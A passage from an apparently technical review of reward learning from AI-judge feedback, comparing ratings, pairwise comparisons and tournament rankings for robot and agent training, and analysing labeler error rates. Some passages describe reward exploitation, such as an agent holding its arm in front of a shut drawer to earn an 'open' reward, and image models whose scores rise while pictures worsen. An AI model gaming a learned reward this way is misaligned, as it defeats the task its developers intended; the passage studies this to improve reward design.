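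Both groups found that a reward model for the drawer task collapsed to predicting the most common label, but only Luu and colleagues balanced the training batches to prevent this. The score baseline might have learned something about the drawer with balanced batches, so its failure is weak evidence against scores.

The comparison method discarded ties, which wasted questions but helped balance the training data by removing uninformative pairs. Suppose 95 of 100 stored images show a shut drawer. About 90% of random pairs then show two shut drawers. If the labeler correctly answers "no difference" for these pairs, the method discards them, and nearly all the remaining pairs have a clear winner. The score method keeps all 95 images, each with a score of zero. The balancing works only if the labeler answers "no difference" when there is none, and Luu and colleagues doubt that it does.

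In the main results of the second experiment, Luu and colleagues did not give the comparison baseline the same improvements as the ratings. They ran its original code, with cross-entropy. In an appendix they gave it the mean absolute error too, and it improved only slightly. They conclude that ambiguous pairs hurt comparisons more than wrong labels do. Balanced batches have no exact counterpart for comparisons, since every usable pair has a winner and a loser. The nearest equivalent would be to choose pairs that are likely to differ, which Wang and colleagues suggest as future work. Every method in the second experiment drew its questions at random.

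In ALFRED, ratings and comparisons were given the same number of questions, but a rating question returned far more labels. The rating labeler received a segment of several steps and rated each step separately. In one example, an agent took 12 steps to fetch a mug, and Gemini rated the first ten "bad", the next "average" and the last, in which the agent picked up the mug, "good". That one question produced 12 labels, which also showed which step deserved the reward. A comparison question about two such segments returned only one label for the pair, so the reward model had to infer which steps made the difference.

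The prompts also differed. The rating prompt defined "average" to include steps that were critical for reaching the goal, such as the target object coming into view. This is a human-written hint about how to do the task, which the comparison prompt lacked. Luu and colleagues credit their prompt design for the ratings' success against the environment's reward.

Both methods began with three human demonstrations of each task and used about 1,000 of the 1,500 questions for a first round of reward learning before the agent started to practice. This left about 25 questions per task for the agent's own behavior. Every demonstration completed its task, so if the first comparisons paired whole demonstrations, there would have been little basis for preferring one over the other. Rating the steps of a successful demonstration still separates the useful steps from the rest.

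The ALFRED result shows that when questions are scarce, rating each step once with a hint works better than comparing each pair of segments once without a hint. Measuring how much of the gap comes from using ratings rather than comparisons would require a comparison baseline with the same hint and with questions about single steps.

The MetaWorld experiments compare the two formats more cleanly, because the labeler saw single images and each question produced one label. The smaller budget probably doesn't matter, since both groups asked about one question per hundred steps. But the task descriptions differed, because Luu and colleagues kept the original wording for comparisons and wrote their own for ratings. For the sweeping task, the comparison labeler's goal was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", while the rating labeler judged whether the cube lay on the hole.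 The soccer descriptions also differed slightly. Only the drawer task had essentially the same description for both labelers, and the two formats tied on it.

Another problem with the soccer result is that the comparison method did worse when Luu and colleagues reran it than Wang and colleagues had reported, although it matched the original results on the other two tasks. Sweeping is therefore the only MetaWorld task on which a comparison baseline performed as first reported and still lost. It is also the task on which two classes worked best, which suggests that the labeler mostly needed to recognize success.

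Ratings also have a smaller advantage, because the number of rating classes can be tuned and comparisons have no such setting. The main MetaWorld results appear to use different numbers of classes for different tasks. Luu and colleagues recommend choosing the number by asking the model to rate the same demonstration several times and checking that the answers are consistent.

They also tested ratings on a real robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations per task. On the drawer task, agents trained on ratings succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for agents given a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for plain imitation. No agents were trained on comparisons, so the experiment supports ratings as a method but doesn't show which format is better.

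### What simulated labels show

Computing the labels from the true reward can separate the effect of the format from that of the labeler. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this without a language model in ten environments: six simulated walking, running or swimming robots, the MetaWorld sweeping task and three driving tasks. They collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, rated each from 1 to 10 by its true return, and made comparisons from the differences in return, leaving out pairs with nearly equal returns. They trained the reward model on ratings by regression and on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Wang and colleagues did. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

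Across the environments, other kinds of label matched or beat comparisons, and Metz and colleagues conclude that the presumed superiority of comparisons is in doubt. This weakens the idea that comparisons win because of the format itself.

The conditions favored ratings, though. The segments came from expert agents at 20 stages of training, so their quality varied widely, and Metz and colleagues used a sample of returns to fix the rating scale in advance. Wang and colleagues' score baseline learned mostly from failures and had no fixed scale. A language model rates under such conditions only if researchers balance the data and define each class.

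In most environments, the best labels were for single moments (a state together with an action) rather than whole segments. Metz and colleagues grouped similar moments into 10,000 clusters and labeled each cluster with its average true reward. They also compared clusters with each other. Both methods generally worked better than labeling whole segments, so labeling moments instead of segments seems to have mattered more than choosing between scores and comparisons. This fits the ALFRED experiment, where ratings were given per step. The result from Metz and colleagues is a best case, since few labelers can judge the exact value of a single moment. Other kinds of label worked better in some environments, such as the swimming task, where demonstrations worked best.

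Metz and colleagues then added errors to the labels by perturbing the true returns used to compute them. For comparisons, this mostly reverses the label when two segments have similar returns. As the errors grew, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons moved away from the true reward faster than those learned from clusters. Neither ratings nor comparisons, the two common formats, was clearly more robust to errors. A language model's errors may follow a different pattern, which limits how well these results apply to language model labels.

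They also found that a learned reward that correlated well with the true one did not reliably produce a good agent. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, agents came close to expert performance even though their rewards correlated poorly with the true reward. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agents fell short of expert performance. Both Wang and colleagues and Luu and colleagues show plots in which the reward from their preferred format follows an expert demonstration more closely. Such plots can reveal a dead reward like the one for the drawer, but they are poor evidence of which of two working rewards will train the better agent.

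Second, the same design choice can help one format and hurt another. In early trials with a simulated running robot, Metz and colleagues replaced the single reward network with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of several networks. Agents trained on comparisons improved until they matched agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on ratings got worse. Wang and colleagues and Luu and colleagues both use ensembles of three networks. If the effect holds for language-model labels, the ensemble put Wang and colleagues' score baseline at a disadvantage, and Luu and colleagues' ratings performed better despite the same disadvantage. This is only a possibility, because the trials used one robot with four runs each.

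### Models trained to score progress

The labelers in both experiments were general-purpose models that were only prompted to judge robots. In 2026, several groups instead fine-tuned vision-language models on robot videos to output a measure of progress. If the weakness of scores comes from the labeler, such training might remove it.

*TOPReward* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to having models write numbers. An earlier method, GVL, gave a model the shuffled frames of a video and asked it for the progress in each. It worked far better with Gemini than with openly available models. *TOPReward* argues that this gap is misleading, because the task also requires the model to follow a strict output format and handle numbers precisely, and a model can understand a video without being good at either. It instead takes the score from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next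 words, so the model never has to write a number. If so, the poor scores that Wang and colleagues got from Gemini-Pro may partly reflect how they asked for them. Giving a preference is easier for the model, since it only has to choose one of three fixed replies.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) trains vision-language models to give three kinds of answer: progress from 0 to 1, completion as 0 or 1, and a comparison as +1, −1 or 0. For the comparison, the model first writes a short description of the physical difference, much like the description step that helped Wang and colleagues.

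Training a model to score progress requires many correct scores. *Robometer* (2026) computes them from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of 100 frames, frame 40 gets a progress of 0.4 and the last frame gets 1. Producing these labels takes almost no work, but they assume that the robot advances steadily, so a robot that pauses halfway still gains progress. The recordings also often continue after the task is done, and the researchers had to inspect ten demonstrations from each data source to find where the task ended. The model chooses among ten equal ranges of progress, so its score is in effect a rating with ten classes. With only a prompt, Gemini did worse with four classes than with two or three, so the training data would have to supply the consistency that Gemini lacked.

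One reason to add comparisons is that time labels make no sense for a failed attempt, which may end no closer to the goal than it began. *Robometer* trains the same model to predict which of two trajectories better carries out the instruction, so that the progress labels set the scale and the comparisons teach finer differences in quality. *Event2Reward* (2026) makes comparisons within a single attempt. If the robot drops an object around frame 12 and has picked it up again by frame 16, the model must give frame 12 less progress than frames 8 and 16. This works for both successful and failed attempts. According to *ProcVLM* (2026), RoboDopamine predicts how far one state has advanced relative to another and combines these differences into a reward.

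Some groups use only one format. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes RoboReward, which trains models to score attempts against a written rubric. A rubric defines every score, while the prompt Wang and colleagues used defined only the top of the scale.

The mixed recipes resemble what White and colleagues proposed for human raters, which was to start with ratings and refine with preferences. They make good engineering sense, but training a model on both formats doesn't reveal which one helps the agent. Finding out would require training the same model with each part left out, then training agents with each resulting model. Accuracy in estimating progress is a weaker test. *ProcVLM* uses it to compare its own model with *Robometer* and RoboDopamine, on clips of 1 to 16 frames that cover about a second. Metz and colleagues found that reward accuracy was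 only loosely related to agent performance, so the most accurate model may not train the best agent.

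## When does ranking a group of trajectories help?

Zhang and colleagues need no reward model to train their trip-planning and research agents. The training algorithm depends only on which attempts were better than the others in a group of attempts at the same request, and a ranking provides that. They argue that rankings keep working after scores stop being useful.

### How bunched scores turn into noise

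Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the standard algorithm for this kind of training. A judge scores every attempt in the group, and GRPO converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the judge gives four attempts 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so GRPO's advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. GRPO therefore gives a gap of 0.02 as much weight as a gap of 0.6.

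This would be harmless if the judge were precise to the second decimal. But if its score for the same attempt moves by 0.02 from one reading to the next, a second round could return 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84, and the agent would get an equally strong push in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen late in training. They found that much scatter in repeated scores, but they show it for only one example request, so their result doesn't establish how common the problem is.

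Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe the same mechanism in text-to-image models. They show that the size of the training update includes a factor of 1 over the group's standard deviation. In their experiments, the scores kept rising while the pictures got worse, becoming oversaturated with one scoring model and unnaturally dark with another. They add that limiting the size of the advantages would shrink the steps without correcting their direction.

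A ranking keeps the order of the attempts but not their scores. For four attempts, Zhang and colleagues turn the ranks into rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, then subtract the mean and divide by the spread as before. The advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the four attempts are equally good and the judge ordered them by chance, whereas equal scores would have given advantages of zero. So ranking also magnifies noise, and it can only help if the judge orders attempts more reliably than it scores them.

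This is plausible because a judge may use a different scale for each separate score, as with the single images of the robot arm. Comparing two attempts in one call avoids the problem. Ranking should therefore help most when attempts are too close for separate scores to distinguish but still differ visibly side by side.

### Five kinds of tournament

Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of arranging the pairwise matches behind their rankings. In each match, the attempt with the higher score wins.

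- **All against all.** Every attempt meets every other, and its reward depends on its share of wins. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the gold standard.
- **One reference.** The agent produces one attempt by always choosing its most probable next word, and the others with some randomness. Each of the others meets only this reference, and their scores in those matches determine the order. Two attempts that both beat the reference never meet, so small differences between them can get lost.
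- **Seeded knockout.** The matches against the reference provide a provisional order, or seeding. The first seed then plays the last, the second plays the second to last, and so on, with winners advancing. This keeps the strongest attempts from eliminating each other early.
- **Double elimination.** The initial pairing is random, and an attempt goes out after two defeats.
- **Swiss system.** Attempts with the same record play each other for a fixed number of rounds, and nobody is eliminated.

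The seeded knockout still depends partly on scores. In a group of eight, four attempts lose in the first round, and their accumulated scores determine their ranks from fifth to eighth.

The table shows how many comparisons each scheme needs, and the win rate of agents trained with it on groups of eight trajectories. The win rate is the share of test requests, excluding ties, on which evaluation judges preferred the agent's trajectory to a stored one from a strong commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's win rate was 16.4%.

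| Scheme | Comparisons for N attempts | For 8 | For 16 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |
| One reference | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |

The judge sees each pair in both orders, so each comparison takes two calls and a seeded knockout of 16 attempts takes 60. Zhang and colleagues list the complexity of the Swiss tournament as N log N, but the figures here follow from the schedule they describe.

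Zhang and colleagues say that the seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as all against all. Their evidence is the win rate after training. They did not measure the accuracy directly, for example by counting how often the two schemes rank the same group in the same order.

The win rates also depend heavily on one of the five kinds of travel request, searching for places nearby. On those requests, the seeded knockout reached 69.9% and all against all reached 66.3%, while the other three schemes reached between 41% and 52%. On the other four kinds, all five schemes averaged between 23.2% and 24.6%, with the seeded knockout last, but these differences are too small to be meaningful with only 50 test requests of each kind. For most of the travel requests, seven comparisons with a single reference did as well as 28 comparisons.

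### Results against score-based training

Zhang and colleagues used the seeded knockout in their main experiments, with groups of 16 for travel and writing and groups of eight for research reports. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter language model that had first learned from example trajectories. They compared this agent with agents trained on scores using GRPO and a related algorithm, GSPO. For the writing column, judges scored written answers one at a time on three public benchmarks.

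| Training | Travel: win rate | Research: win rate (valid answers) | Writing: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 16.4% | 16.7% (32%) | 72.2 |
| Scores, GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% (17%) | 73.6 |
| Scores, GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% (21%) | 73.0 |
| Seeded knockout | 41.8% | 64.3% (99%) | 80.3 |

The research win rates count only requests for which the agent produced a valid answer, so the rate for GRPO is based on 17 of the 100 test requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing answers mainly to agents running out of context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

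Qwen3-Max supplied the rankings during training and was also one of the two evaluation judges, together with Claude-4-Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues report only the average of the two judges' results. If bias from Qwen3-Max explained the whole gain on travel requests, the win rate would have to be about 67% under Qwen3-Max while staying at 16% under Claude-4-Sonnet. That seems unlikely, but a smaller bias could easily be present.

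The language-model evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. This suggests that the gains are broadly real, but does not show whether the disagreements favored the new method. The researchers also tested an agent on place searches from Amap, a Chinese mapping service, where explicit metrics determine success. Accuracy rose, apparently from 75% to 83%, but the comparison was with an unspecified baseline rather than an agent trained on scores.

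A bigger problem is that the two judges saw different things. The ranking judge saw the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answer, while the score judge saw only the answer. The final evaluation covered both the process and the answer, and the printed prompt for travel requests gives the process 60% of the total. The ranked agents were therefore trained on everything the evaluation measured, while the scored agents were trained on less than half of it. This could also explain the missing research answers, since a judge that sees only the answer cannot mark down wasteful searching, which the ranking judge was told to penalize.

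The compression argument also doesn't explain well why the score-trained agents hardly improved on travel requests. Compression should set in as an agent gets good, and these agents started out losing five matches in six. Ranking worked for an agent that began with no training on examples. Its win rate on nearby searches rose from 0 to 71% in 160 steps, but no score-trained agent went through the same test.

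The ranking method also did better with larger groups. Its win rate on travel requests was 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent attempt to learn from.

No experiment had the score judge read as many trajectories as the ranking judge. The 60 calls used to rank a group of 16 involve reading 120 trajectories, enough to score each of the 16 seven times. If the problem with scores is random noise, averaging seven of them would reduce it by a factor of about 2.6.

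### A closer comparison

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. It compares methods for training an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The methods use the same agent, training data, judge and group size of eight, and differ only in how they turn the judge's feedback into a reward.

Their tournament pairs the eight attempts at random, and the judge picks the better of each pair without scoring them, using a list of five to seven criteria written for that request. Each winner gets a point and advances. The three rounds take four, two and one calls to the judge, or seven in total. At the end, four attempts have no points, two have one, the runner-up has two and the winner has three. A good attempt can go out early if it meets the best one first, so Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament up to eight times with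 new random pairings and add up the points. In a second version, the judge reads four attempts at once and picks the best two, which takes three calls per tournament.

The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for research reports, after each of the first two passes through the training data.

| Feedback | Judge calls per request | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
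| One overall score per attempt | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score per criterion, combined first | 40 to 56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score per criterion, normalized separately | 40 to 56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, ten settings | 3 to 56 | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 |

Ranking clearly beat a single overall score, but its lead over the best use of scores was much smaller. That method, in the third row, normalizes each criterion's scores within the group before combining them, so that a criterion on which all attempts do equally well does not outweigh the others. After the second pass, it matched the method that compares all pairs. The ten tournament settings averaged 51.8 at that point, about one point more than either method, but four of the ten did worse than both.

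The best tournament setting led by more than four points, but Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the results were erratic. The setting with three repeats of the two-way tournament gave the best result after the first pass and one of the worst after the second. When results vary this much, picking the best of ten settings after the fact probably overstates the gain.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether scores do poorly because GRPO divides by their spread. They included Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips that division. After the second pass, it reached 37.4 with one overall score, which was better than GRPO, and 37.5 with a score per criterion, which was worse. Removing the division did not solve the problem, which suggests that the problem was in the scores themselves.

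Here too, the training judge was also the judge in the main evaluation. Yang and colleagues re-evaluated the agents from the first pass with a different judge from the same family of models. All four tournament settings they retested still led, scoring between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best score method. The order of the score methods changed, though, and the one that combined the criteria first fell from best to worst. The retest left out the agents from the second pass, by which time separate normalization had caught up with all pairs.

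On a separate health benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, the gaps were much narrower. Agents trained with tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, those trained with all pairs scored 51.7, and those trained with the score methods scored 48.2 to 50.6.

A run with one tournament per request took 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 hours for the score methods, even though a tournament uses one fewer call per request than giving each attempt one overall score. Each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one, and every call covers two long reports, which may explain some of the difference.

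### One random reference, or every pair

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for written answers, mainly creative writing, needs few comparisons. It picks one answer from the group at random as a reference and compares the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. The method does not divide these advantages by their spread.

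This avoids magnification and needs only about one comparison per answer, but it is coarse. If the random reference is the best of 16 answers, the second best gets −1, the same as the worst. Jia and colleagues say that the advantages average zero, so they need no further normalization. That holds if every comparison has one winner, but their rule gives +1 only to an answer that wins every vote. If a comparison took two votes and the judge guessed at random, only a quarter of answers would get +1, and the average would be −0.5.

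They report that their model improved more steadily than one trained on scores and was less prone to reward exploitation. They trained their judge model specifically to compare pieces of writing, so the result is weak evidence about how well a general-purpose model given only a prompt would work as a judge.

*Pref-GRPO* instead compares every pair of images in both orders, which would take 56 comparisons for a group of eight. Each image's reward is its win rate. *Pref-GRPO* reports an overall gain of 5.84% on a benchmark its researchers built, with larger gains on rendering text and on logical relationships. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the evaluation and a different model made the training comparisons, which avoids the problem of using the same judge for both.

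*Pref-GRPO* also presents the wider spread of win rates as an advantage over scores. But the method divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so a wider spread alone cannot help. Win rates can help because each image takes part in many comparisons, so one wrong answer matters less. Comparisons also remove any bias that shifts all scores equally, but not a bias toward a particular style, since a judge that likes dark pictures can prefer them in a comparison too.

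### Ranked lists for robot control

Researchers in robot control ranked trajectories earlier, for a different reason. They wanted more training pairs from each question. If a labeler prefers B to A and then C to B, it presumably also prefers C to A, so the researchers get that third pair without asking about it.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) built on this by comparing each new segment with one earlier segment, either the most recent or the best so far, and inferring further preferences from the chain of answers. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete ranked list from a fixed dataset. The labeler compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half,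 and so on until the segment has a place. Segments the labeler calls equal share a level. Ranking 16 segments this way takes at most 49 questions, and the resulting list contains 120 pairs. The reward model then learns from pairs drawn from the list.

Neither method used a language model as the labeler. The main simulated experiments in both papers used labels computed from a reward function, although one paper has "human feedback" in its title. Such labels are consistent, or nearly so when the researchers add errors on purpose, so it is safe to infer further preferences from them. Whether a language model is that consistent has to be tested.

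### When preferences run in circles

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how often two Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, when comparing written answers from a public dataset. This happened in 10.8% of samples for the model with 8 billion parameters and 7.6% for the one with 70 billion. When the judges considered only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. A judge that chose at random for each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

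Even these modest rates can produce several circular triples in a group, because a group contains many triples. Eight attempts form 56 triples, and 16 attempts form 560. If 7.6% of them were circular, a group of eight would contain about four circular triples and a group of 16 about 43. Tripathi and colleagues did not test trajectories. The rates for trajectories could be higher late in training, when attempts are nearly equal, or lower with stronger judges.

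The schemes cope with circles differently. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. Under all against all, A, B and C each win two matches and tie, which is a sensible result. In a knockout, the draw decides:

- If A meets B first, C wins the tournament.
- If A meets C first, B wins.
- If B meets C first, A wins.

Repeating the tournament with new draws, as Yang and colleagues do, evens out the effect of any one draw. Comparing every attempt only with a single reference can't reveal cycles, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the other attempts are never compared with each other. In a ranked list, each cycle can add a wrong label to the training data, because the computer infers a preference that the judge would have contradicted.

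Another difficulty with asking for a whole ranking in one question is that the order of A and B may depend on what else is in the group. Ideally it should not, and the Plackett-Luce model assumes that it does not. Tripathi and colleagues had the judges rank A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether A and B had changed places. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one when the third option was listed last, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it was listed first. Some of these reversals might have occurred even if the judge had ranked the same three answers twice, but Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

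This affects the groups of three to five images that Katkuri and colleagues had a model rank, and the version of the tournament in which the judge picks two winners out of four. Rankings built from separate pairwise matches avoid it, because the judge compares only two options at a time.

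## How often are the labels wrong, and what do the errors do?

A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once, but a judge can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Counting those errors requires knowing the correct answer to every question, so most of the measurements below come from simulators, where the exact positions of the agent and objects determine which of two states is closer to the goal.

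### Measured accuracy

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, tested four language models in three small grid worlds. In each world, an agent has to walk to a target square. Nothing blocks the way in the simplest world, and in the others the agent must find keys to one or two locked doors. The prompt described two consecutive states in words and asked whether the step from the first to the second was good. Lin and colleagues then fitted a score model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and checked how often its scores ordered each pair correctly. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 pairs per world, where guessing would give 50%.

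| Labeler | No door: labels | No door: fitted | One door: labels | One door: fitted | Two doors: labels | Two doors: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 77% | 54% | 55% | 58% | 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 89% | 65% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 98% | 89% | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

GPT-4 made almost no labeling errors, while the smallest model did little better than guessing when there was a door. Doors probably make labeling harder because a step away from the target can be progress if it leads to a key. The fitted scores were always at least as accurate as the labels they were fitted to, and often much more accurate.

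Accuracy also depends on how different the two options are. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs of images into ten groups by the true difference in progress. As the difference grew, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V generally gave more correct answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer "no difference" answers. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening the drawer and pushing the soccer ball. On every task, correct answers outnumbered wrong ones. *PRIMT* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing model labels with those of human experts, both for vision-language models and for language models that read text.

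A single accuracy figure therefore means little unless you know how the researchers chose the pairs. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) took 100 images per task from expert runs and asked small open models to compare every pair in both orders. The 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 was right on 48% to 59% of pairs in four MetaWorld tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right on 60% to 75% in three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Always choosing the image in the same position would have scored 49.5%.

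That test was probably harsher than it sounds. The experts reached the goal within the 50 recorded steps, so many images must have looked nearly identical, but the test still had a right and a wrong answer for every pair except an image compared with itself. Müller and Kudenko add that some pairs have no obvious answer. For example, one image may show the robot firmly gripping a door that has barely moved, while the other shows the door further open after the robot has let go. Their rule put the door's position first, so a labeler that gave more weight to the grip would be marked wrong.

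Some labels are wrong because the model lacks a skill, such as counting. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, gave language models two lists of positions that an agent had visited in a 10-by-10 grid and asked which list was better. The agent earned a point for each step it spent on the goal square, so choosing the better list usually required counting those steps. Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1, which could write and run code, labeled all 100 test pairs correctly. In one example printed in the paper, a model used a few lines of Python to find that the agent had spent 68 steps on the goal in one list and 71 in the other. Those lines are in effect the true reward function. When a labeler can be perfect by running such code, an engineer could use the code as the reward instead.

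Small models are also poor at judging written answers. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found that models with about one billion parameters or fewer had accuracy within two points of 50% on three datasets of paired answers. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 90% on one dataset, but no model beat chance on the one with the noisiest human labels.

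### Random and systematic errors

Two labelers with the same accuracy can affect an agent very differently. Suppose one segment is clearly better than another, but the labeler picks the worse one 30% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability of preferring the better segment matches its observed share of the labels, 0.7, so the fitted gap between the two returns is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

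| Wrong labels for the pair | Fitted gap in favor of the better segment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 45% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.85 |

If fewer than half of the labels for a pair are wrong, the gap between the two fitted scores shrinks but keeps its sign, so the reward still leads the agent in the right direction. A fitted model can therefore be more accurate than its labels. If seven of ten labels for a pair are right, the model orders the pair correctly every time. A labeler seldom judges one pair ten times, but a reward model gives similar states similar scores, so errors in the labels for similar pairs average out in much the same way.

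The averaging works only if the errors are random. If the labeler mistakes a shut drawer for an open one whenever the arm is in front of it, every similar pair gets the same wrong label. The fitted gap then has the wrong sign, and more labels only make the reward model more confident in it. This may have happened with Llama-3 8B in the world with one door, where fitting a model to 3,500 labels raised accuracy by only one point, less than it should have if the errors were independent.

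Reinforcement learning makes systematic errors worse because the agent looks for states with a high reward. Suppose 1% of the stored images show the arm hiding a shut drawer, and the labeler judges the drawer to be fully open in all of them. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an image, so the labeler could still be 98% accurate. But the reward model would rate the hidden drawer as highly as an open one, and holding the arm in front of the drawer is much easier than opening it.

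Müller and Kudenko's experiments also suggest that average accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm label errors do. In one set of runs, they fitted a reward model to the labels and added its output directly to a sparse reward for success. This helped with opening a window (55% of labels right in their accuracy test) and opening a microwave (75%), but interfered with learning to turn on a stove burner (70%). The comparison is rough, with five runs per task, but it is consistent with the kind of error mattering more than the number.

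A model can also make a consistent error that doesn't bias the reward toward any state. Ovis2, for example, picked the second image in 81% to 94% of its answers. Because the images are in random order, each one benefits equally often, and the contradictory labels push the learned values closer together without favoring any state. But shuffling doesn't cancel a bias toward something visible in the image.

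### Asking more than once

If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three answers is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. A majority of five is right 84% of the time. The gain is small for a labeler close to guessing. If each answer is right 54% of the time, a majority of three is right only 56% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested repetition with synthetic labels in the world with two doors. They added random errors to correct rankings to lower accuracy to between 60% and 90%, and simulated up to ten answers per pair. At 60% accuracy, agents earned nothing with one answer per pair and nearly optimal returns with ten. A vote among ten such answers would be right only about 73% of the time, so the score model's averaging across similar pairs must also have contributed.

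The errors in that experiment were independent by design, but real labelers may repeat their mistakes, so the test with Mixtral is more informative. In four environments, Lin and colleagues asked Mixtral about each pair five times. Agents trained on these labels, with the reward described later in this section, learned faster and achieved higher returns than agents trained on single answers. The largest gain was in the world with one door, where Mixtral's single answers were 65% accurate. At least some of its errors must therefore have varied from one answer to the next.

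Asking about the same pair five times takes five times as many queries as asking once. If the errors are random, using those five queries on five different pairs also averages them out, and it covers more of the environment. Repeating a question does show how consistent the labeler is on a particular pair, and Lin and colleagues use the share of answers that agree as the labeler's confidence. This measure catches random errors but misses systematic ones, because a labeler that misreads a picture the same way five times gets a high confidence score.

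A language model chooses its next word from a list of probabilities. If it gives "first" a probability of 0.7 and "second" 0.3, sampling the answer many times would only recover those numbers. If the model's operator exposes the probabilities, reading them directly gives a soft label of 0.7 from a single call.

The same method gives finer scores. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9. For the first answer, it gives 6 a probability of 0.15, 7 a probability of 0.45 and 8 a probability of 0.40. For the second, the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.25 and 6.75.

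*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways to get a judgment when language models judge written answers: averaging over the model's distribution of judgments and taking its most likely judgment. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered four models and both scores and comparisons. With scores, part of the gain came from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1 8B scored answers one at a time, its most likely scores tied in 35% of pairs, and the averages picked the better answer in 69% of those ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, the most likely scores still tied in 24% of pairs.

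They also found that asking the judge to explain itself first can make it less accurate. Written reasoning concentrates the probabilities on one option, which leaves less to average. When they averaged the probabilities, scores without an explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Explanations mostly helped judges that only named the better answer, except GPT-4o on one dataset. Likewise, in the robot experiments, describing the two images before choosing helped on three of four tasks. A labeler that writes an explanation needs to be sampled repeatedly, because the final probabilities reflect only the explanation it happened to write.

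A model's internal activations may also contain information that doesn't show up in its answer or the probabilities. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe, a very small classifier, on the activations of Qwen 3 0.6B. With 500 labeled pairs of written answers, the probe was 58%, 75% and 62% accurate on three datasets where the model's judgments were about 50% accurate. Automatically rewording the prompt changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Whether a probe would help as much with robot images is an open question.

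### Leaving out doubtful pairs

Abstention improves accuracy by removing guesses. Suppose a labeler gets 90% of 60 clear pairs right and guesses at random on 40 unclear ones, for an overall accuracy of 74%. If it abstains on the unclear pairs, the remaining 60 labels are 90% accurate.

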